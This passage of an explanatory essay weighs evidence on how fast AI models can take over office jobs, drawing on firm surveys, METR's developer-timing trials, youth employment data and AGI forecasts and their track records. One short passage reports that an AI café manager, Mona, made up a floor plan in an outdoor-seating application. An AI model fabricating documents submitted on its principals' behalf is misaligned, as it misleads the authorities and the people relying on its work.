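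There is some evidence of such differences. *Entreprises françaises* (Mouabbi and Stumpner, 2026) compares survey answers from firms in twelve euro-area countries and finds that French firms reported much lower AI use than the others. Differences in firm size and industry did not explain the gap. The models' ability can't explain it either, since French firms can presumably buy the same models as their neighbours. French firms mentioned worries about data, privacy and ethics more often.

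Another survey is harder to interpret. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 per cent of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI early in the year, mainly in support functions. They conclude that the main challenge is now using AI to make lasting improvements, more than adopting it. That fits Furman's view, but firms might also keep AI in support functions because the models can't do the firms' main work.

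The quick adoption of AI in programming is the best evidence that firms can move fast when a tool works. But a programmer can often start using an agent without a committee's approval, automatic tests catch many of its mistakes, and a bad change is easy to undo. By contrast, before letting a model approve loans, a lender would have to decide who is responsible for the bad ones.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

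METR has twice measured how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. The developers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long they took. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Data from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
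| Ten who returned for the second trial | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI slowed developers down in early 2025 and probably sped them up by the end of the year, though the confidence intervals for both later estimates include no effect. METR thinks the second trial understates the gain because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some developers. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

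A trial could miss most of the effect if developers don't submit the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Suppose a developer has eight five-hour tasks on which AI saves 5 per cent of the time, and two twenty-hour tasks that it cuts to two hours each. All ten take 80 hours without AI and 42 with it, a saving of almost half. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will measure a saving of 5 per cent.

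Timing the work had also become difficult because some developers ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked. An outside analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20 per cent after deliberately generous allowances for the missing tasks and developers.

Counting output avoids having to time people, but the quality and length of what they produce can change. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must therefore have more than doubled what each researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with this calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If agents write two lines where a person would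 write one, eight times as much code amounts to only four times as much work.

Even if models made workers much faster, that wouldn't show that the models had learned the job. The developers in METR's study had a median of ten years' experience and were working on projects they knew, so they could supply information the model lacked and reject its bad suggestions. The lender's analyst could do the same with a model that had no information about the late leases.

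### Beyond programming

For other office work, the recent evidence comes mostly from what firms and experts report. In the French survey, only 31 per cent of the firms that used generative AI said it had already made them more productive. Their answers may be inaccurate, since METR found that even programmers are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says he believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what the staff of the Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it. The Council then had about 35 staff, from recent graduates to established academics. Many of his friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of this claim.

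If Furman is right, models can already do a lot of demanding analysis. But his claim is about reproducing work whose purpose and final form are known, and he treats what the council should do next as a separate, more important question. The remaining ten people would presumably choose the topics and spot the mistakes. A roughly similar test for the lender would be whether a model could write last year's risk summaries with help from the head of the credit committee.

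National statistics show little sign so far that AI has raised productivity. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent with the accompanying rise in share prices. This gain comes from spending, and would have happened even if nobody had found a use for the models. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

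Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, told 冯 that he saw no effect of AI in the productivity figures. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) also finds no break in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in American productivity began for reasons that predate generative AI.

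Furman's three kinds of firm help explain how large gains for some workers could barely show in the overall figures. Suppose a tenth of the workforce becomes 20 per cent more productive, another tenth becomes 10 per cent less productive while learning to use AI, and nothing changes for everyone else. Output per hour rises by only 1 per cent. Spread over three years, that would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. The figures would look much the same if AI were not very useful, so they can't settle the argument between Patel and Furman.

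### Fewer jobs for young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month to compare employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups. That gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 per cent.

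The declines in employment came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, since departures also fell. They were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment held steady or rose in occupations where people mostly work alongside it.

This suggests that AI is responsible for some of the gap, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they haven't shown cause and effect. They also compared the most and least exposed groups after adjusting for other differences between occupations:

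| Adjusted for | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer clearly different from zero. The market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may affect graduates' jobs most, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT was released, and the gap is smaller in national surveys.

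Other studies disagree about the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes Danish research that found the same age pattern, but no link between it and whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. An American study, by contrast, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that didn't.

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. Since November 2022, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds have fallen by 28.3 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 per cent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). However, *Generative AI*, the study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that produced these figures, also found that fewer people were leaving their jobs, and that total employment did not differ significantly between firms using AI intensively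 and other firms.

The French figure isn't directly comparable with the American 19 per cent, because it counts new hires rather than everyone in work. If a firm with 100 young employees normally hires 20 a year and loses 20, cutting its hiring by 28 per cent leaves it with about 94 after a year. If fewer young employees also leave, the total may hardly change.

A general slowdown in hiring could explain part of these findings. Permanent hires of young people fell even in the least exposed French occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American hiring rates had fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure. This could hurt young people in exposed jobs most, because more of them finish a degree before starting work and so depend on new hiring. But the researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

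Much customer service work consists of answering common requests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that employment has fallen substantially among the youngest customer service workers and the youngest software developers. Employment among older customer service workers held fairly steady or grew, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford. So firms don't seem to have replaced whole departments, though models may be answering simple requests that new recruits used to handle.

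### What a change in jobs can say about adaptability

The lender could cut most of its analysts' jobs with a model that never learned anything unfamiliar. Suppose its ten analysts spend 70 per cent of their time on standard forecasts and summaries. If a model takes over all of that work, three analysts can do the rest. A developer could have trained the model on those common tasks in advance and spread the cost over thousands of lenders.

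The lender might also keep all ten and take on more borrowers. Mihov gives the example of radiologists, whom people once expected AI to make redundant. He says hospitals now want more of them because each can read many more scans with AI. So employment can hold up even when models are very capable, and it can fall even when they adapt badly.

Looking at which jobs change is more informative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice and from colleagues. In the lender's office, accounting is codified knowledge, while a sense of which borrowers are hiding something is tacit. Young people's employment has fallen in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment has grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

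This is what one would expect if models had the analyst's education but couldn't yet learn the rest of her job. It is only weak evidence, because firms find it easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss experienced staff, and they may need those staff to check the models' work. If employers began to need fewer experienced people in jobs that rely heavily on tacit knowledge, while doing just as much of that work, that would be stronger evidence that models were learning on the job.

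The data also lag behind the models. The American payroll records end in June 2026, and METR's second trial mostly tested the AI tools of late 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on unfamiliar games, came out in September. If firms held back because earlier models weren't capable enough, and Astra is much more capable, firms that change little else should soon be giving it work they wouldn't give its predecessors.

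## What forecasters predict, and how past predictions have fared

A lender that hires an analyst for the next five years is making a guess about what AI models will be able to do by 2031. Many people have published predicted dates that might help, but the dates are for different events.

Forecasts of "AGI" are particularly hard to use because people disagree about what the term means. On 6 September 2026, three days after ARC Prize published Astra's results, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester criticizes Marcus too, because several of the ten requirements for AGI in a bet of his look more like superintelligence. The definition closest to what the lender wants to know is an older one from OpenAI's Sam Altman,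 quoted by a participant in a forum thread started by intenex, which describes AGI as roughly a median person whom a firm could hire as a remote co-worker.

In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week, including emailing people for missing invoices. He gave 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as quickly as a person. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, said in an interview that agents that could work like an employee or an intern were about ten years away (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, predicts when AI could do all of an AI company's research and development.

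The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which is an agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. According to Digg, Legg sees a 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI before 2028. Chollet said in March 2026 that he expected AGI in the early 2030s. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he brought his forecast forward after Astra's results, without giving a new date.

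| Made | Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Douglas and Bricken | An agent that reliably does someone's taxes on request | End of 2026 |
| June 2025 | Patel | A small business's taxes, from start to finish | 50% by 2028 |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | Flexible continual learning | 50% by end of 2028 |
| June 2025 | Patel | Learning any white-collar job as fast as a person | 50% by 2032 |
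| 2025 | Bouchard | AGI, which requires quick learning | Under 0.1% by end of 2032 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | Agents that work like an employee or intern | About 2035 |
| March 2026 | Chollet | AGI, meaning human efficiency at acquiring any human skill | Early 2030s, since shortened |
| 2026 | Patel | More demand for human software engineers than in 2026 | True in 2028 |
| July 2026 | Wiblin | Fully automated AI research and development | "Imaginable" in 2027, "plausible" in 2028 |
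| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI, meaning the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 to 2029 |
| November 2026 | Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

Some of these forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Legg and Patel could both be right if a model can do most typical mental tasks by the end of 2027 but needs another five years to learn a job as fast as the lender's analyst did. Patel's tax forecast is about work most like the analyst's second week, when she had to notice that something was missing and find it, while his 2032 forecast is about work more like her fourth week.

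Bouchard disagrees with almost everyone else in the table, and gives a probability so low that a well-calibrated forecaster would expect at most one in a thousand such events to happen. That much confidence is hard to justify, especially now that models have produced the kind of new results whose absence Bouchard cited as evidence. Bouchard also cited AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) who had put the median date for AGI after 2045, but those estimates predate the 2026 models.

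Expert predictions range from 2028 to 25 years away, a spread Wiblin attributes to four unanswered questions. Nobody knows how many different skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help, or whether current training leaves out something essential, such as learning from few examples. It is also unclear how far training on checkable work improves other work, and how much faster research would go if AI did all of it but computing power stayed scarce. The question about checkable work matters most to the lender, which doesn't particularly need a model that can improve itself.

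### Turning a trend into a date

Forecasters can also extend a trend and read off the date at which it reaches some target. METR's November report gives the figures for one such calculation. Public models had 50 per cent time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. The wait for a longer horizon is

months = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings away, or between nine and ten months. A work year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, or about 22 months. Wiblin notes that horizons doubled only every seven months until the middle of 2024, so the last column shows what would happen if progress returned to that pace:

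| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Work month (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Summer 2030 |

The lender would want a success rate above 50 per cent. If success falls with task length along METR's curve, with the same illustrative slope as before, a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. At the current pace, models would reach 80 per cent on month-long tasks in spring 2028. A 99 per cent success rate requires a horizon about a hundred times as long as the task, which models would reach for month-long tasks in about September 2029.

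Wiblin says someone who already knows a project well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time METR's experts take. To match a month of that person's work, a model would need a time horizon ten times longer, which would take another year to reach.

A second trend comes from the Remote Labor Index, where the best automation rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent in about eight months. Because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent, it makes more sense to extend the trend in the odds of passing. The best agent went from failing 39 projects for each one it passed to failing about 5.3. The odds of passing therefore rose roughly 7.3-fold, and their logarithm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the automation rate, rose by about 0.25 a month.

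If that continues, the rate reaches 50 per cent a little under seven months after July 2026 and 90 per cent after about 15 and a half. Other assumptions give much later dates:

| Assumption | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds keep rising at the same pace | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Only half that pace, because changes to the test setup caused the rest | Late summer 2027 | Early 2029 |
| The percentage rises in a straight line | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |

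Past forecasting errors give some reason to distrust straight-line extrapolation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked his own forecasts and found that he had tended to misread early gains from low scores as small. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

The second row is an illustration, since nobody has measured how much the longer time limit, extra software and second agent contributed. Developers can't repeat all of those improvements. The first result is based on six accepted projects, so one more or one fewer would noticeably change the slope.

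The curve might also level off below 90 per cent. If a second freelancer would satisfy the same client only 80 per cent of the time, a model as good as a freelancer would not reach 90 per cent.

A steep trend over a few months can also be misleading. In the months to May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was growing at a rate that would multiply it about 85-fold in a year. Wiblin calculated that at this pace it would equal world GDP in early 2028. The same pace would have taken it from $47 billion in May to more than $200 billion by September. According to Todd, the September figure was about $65 billion, which is still remarkable growth but less than a third of what the trend implied.

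The two capability trends cover mostly software tasks, and freelance projects that lean towards pictures and sound. Even if both continue, they don't measure whether a model can take over a job that nobody has divided into tasks. A few experiments come closer to testing this. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm where an AI manager called Mona supervises two baristas over Slack. Mona got the café an electricity supplier and applied for outdoor seating, but it made up the floor plan for the application. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them. In two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

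Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so the loss is weaker evidence than the eggs. Wiblin thinks models have gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at such work, but says no existing test can show whether they are improving at it as quickly as at well-defined tasks. Extrapolating to general knowledge work would require knowing that rate.

### Predictions that came true early

Todd compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by AI experts, superforecasters, the public, AI company leaders and himself. Most had expected slower progress, and superforecasters and the public were furthest off. Todd had considered himself more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

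The biggest miss was also in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 28 years earlier. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a breakthrough, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". As late as July 2026, Wiblin said the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected had not happened yet.

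People who design and run tests have made similar mistakes. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for the year, and within weeks she decided that her software forecasts were much too cautious. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to complete its games, but Astra needed fewer than most of the people who succeeded. o3's strong result on the first ARC-AGI test had already surprised Chollet (2024), who wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

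He was still too cautious about the third test. A participant in the thread started by intenex quotes him as predicting that a leading model would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly developers targeted it, but it took six months. OpenAI may have targeted the test more directly than he assumed, which would explain part of his error, but nobody outside the company knows how much it prepared for such games.

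### Predictions that came true late, or not yet

In January 2025, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Whether they did depends on what counts as an agent. Willison thought that coding agents able to use tools well had already arrived by October, but that agents able to replace people and learn on the job were definitely not coming in 2025. Karpathy meant the second kind when he predicted that agents would take "a decade". Two months later he described new coding agents as a powerful alien tool, which Wiblin calls a complete reversal. Karpathy had changed his view of programming, but his forecast also covered continual learning, which those agents still lacked.

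Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Sixteen months later, Anthropic said AI was writing 80 per cent of the company's own code. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests reading "six months" from the head of an AI company as six to 18 months.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, revisited arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling. They implied time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. METR's central estimate passed eight hours early in 2026, about half a year later than those arguments implied.

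Douglas and Bricken forecast an agent that can reliably do someone's taxes, and the deadline for that forecast is less than four weeks away. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit, which is well short of what most people would want before letting it file a tax return.

*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, has been more accurate than its reputation for being extreme might suggest. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual figure.

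### Whether the errors lean one way

The misses look different when grouped by the kind of claim:

| Claim | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, survey median | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, survey median | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
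| Share of work tasks done with AI help, most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Effects on GDP and employment, most forecasters | Small so far | Small so far |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The median forecasts were fairly accurate on most benchmarks, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. So "almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong. The survey's respondents expected a higher FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 than Todd did for the end of 2026.

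Recent forecasts have mostly been too low for benchmarks and AI companies' revenue, and about right for the wider economy. Predictions that AI would soon do whole jobs have tended to come true late, if at all. This fits what firms report, since a model can get much better at individual tasks before anyone reorganizes a department around it. A forecaster's accuracy on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that they can predict when a lender could do without its analyst.

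These errors aren't independent, however, because one surprise can make a dozen forecasts miss in the same direction. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. The new pace continued. Three of his formal forecasts still landed within his ranges, but the two that missed were both much too slow. An unexpected slowdown would cause similar errors in the other direction.

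Older forecasts were not consistently too early or too late. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside their 90 per cent ranges was for the video game Angry Birds, where they had been too confident that AI would beat people.

Forecasters who now predict faster progress to correct for past caution could therefore overshoot, particularly for dates after 2030. Patel argued in 2025 that developers can't keep multiplying their training compute beyond this decade, because chips, power and money will all run short. Wiblin expects AI to be using a huge fraction of the world's new chips by then, which would leave fewer to divert from phones and games. Both think progress would probably slow then unless researchers find something new, so Patel puts much of the probability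 of AGI before 2030 and expects a lower chance in each later year.
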